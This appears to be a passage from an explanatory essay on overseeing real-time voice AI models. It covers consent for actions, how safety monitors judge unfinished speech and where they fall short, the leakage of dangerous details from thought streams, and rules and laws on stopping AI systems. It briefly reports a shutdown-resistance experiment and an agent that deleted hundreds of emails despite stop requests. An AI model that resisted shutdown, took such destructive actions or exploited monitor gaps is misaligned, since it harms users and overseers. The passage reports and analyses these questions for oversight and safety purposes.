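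A voice model can keep talking and listening while the harness holds an action, such as a payment or a deletion, for approval. Approving with a button is safer than approving by speech, because a model that is always listening will hear many sounds that resemble consent. Some voice models already respond to a murmured "ok" as if it were a request, a mistake that would be more serious if the "ok" authorised a payment.

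### Judging unfinished output

Many AI services run a second program, often called a monitor, that checks a model's output for harmful content. With a turn-based text model, the monitor can check the whole reply before the user sees any of it. A voice model starts speaking before its reply is complete, so the monitor has to judge incomplete sentences.

A spoken reply that starts "If you mix bleach and ammonia" may continue with a warning about toxic gas or with directions for making it. A monitor that stops the speech at "ammonia" will block the warning, while one that waits for the full sentence may let the user hear the directions. Monitors can instead estimate whether a reply will become harmful. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), researchers at Anthropic trained a text filter to estimate after each token whether the complete answer would be harmful, so that software could stop the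 answer partway.

Frequent checks also create more false alarms. If a monitor checks all 3,000 slices of output in a ten-minute call and wrongly objects to one in a thousand, it will raise three false alarms per call. If it checked only 40 finished replies per call at the same error rate, it would raise one about every 25 calls. False alarms would probably come in clusters, because neighbouring slices contain much the same material, so there would be fewer separate interruptions than false alarms. Even so, a monitor for continuous speech has to be much more accurate on each check to interrupt as rarely as one that checks finished replies.

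The system could also delay the voice slightly to give the monitor time to check it. But a one-second buffer would raise the turn-taking latency of Thinking Machines' interaction model from 0.40 to 1.40 seconds, making it slower than GPT-realtime-2.0, at 1.18 seconds. Without a buffer, the monitor can stop the rest of a sentence, but the user will already have heard the beginning. The model can correct a wrong dosage a few seconds later, but only if the user is still there.

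GPT-Live's server only estimates where each message ends, so a monitor built for complete messages must either wait until the estimate is final or judge a message whose boundaries may still change.

Parallel thinking streams could give a monitor earlier warning, because a harmful plan might appear in them before the model responds. But dangerous details can also leak from unfinished thoughts into the reply, as happened in tests by Yakushev and colleagues, so a monitor would have to read the thoughts at least as fast as the model uses them.

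### Rules about stopping

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models and opened it to public consultation. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the draft bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. According to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026), the draft should guide model development in 2027 and beyond. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal) adds that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules, and that Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

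A rule that models must accept shutdown would help in a situation like Palisade's experiment, because it settles whether the shutdown or the task comes first. It can't help when a message never reaches the model. If the harness was holding Yue's stop requests in a queue, the agent could have obeyed every request that reached it and still have deleted hundreds of emails.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings the system "to a halt in a safe state". The requirement applies to the whole system, which must both receive the stop command and end safely, so it is doubtful that a button that merely asked the model to stop would comply. The high-risk category mainly covers regulated products and sensitive uses such as hiring, credit and critical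 infrastructure, so an assistant that sorts somebody's private email would probably fall outside it. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, so anyone relying on the requirement should check which date is now in force.
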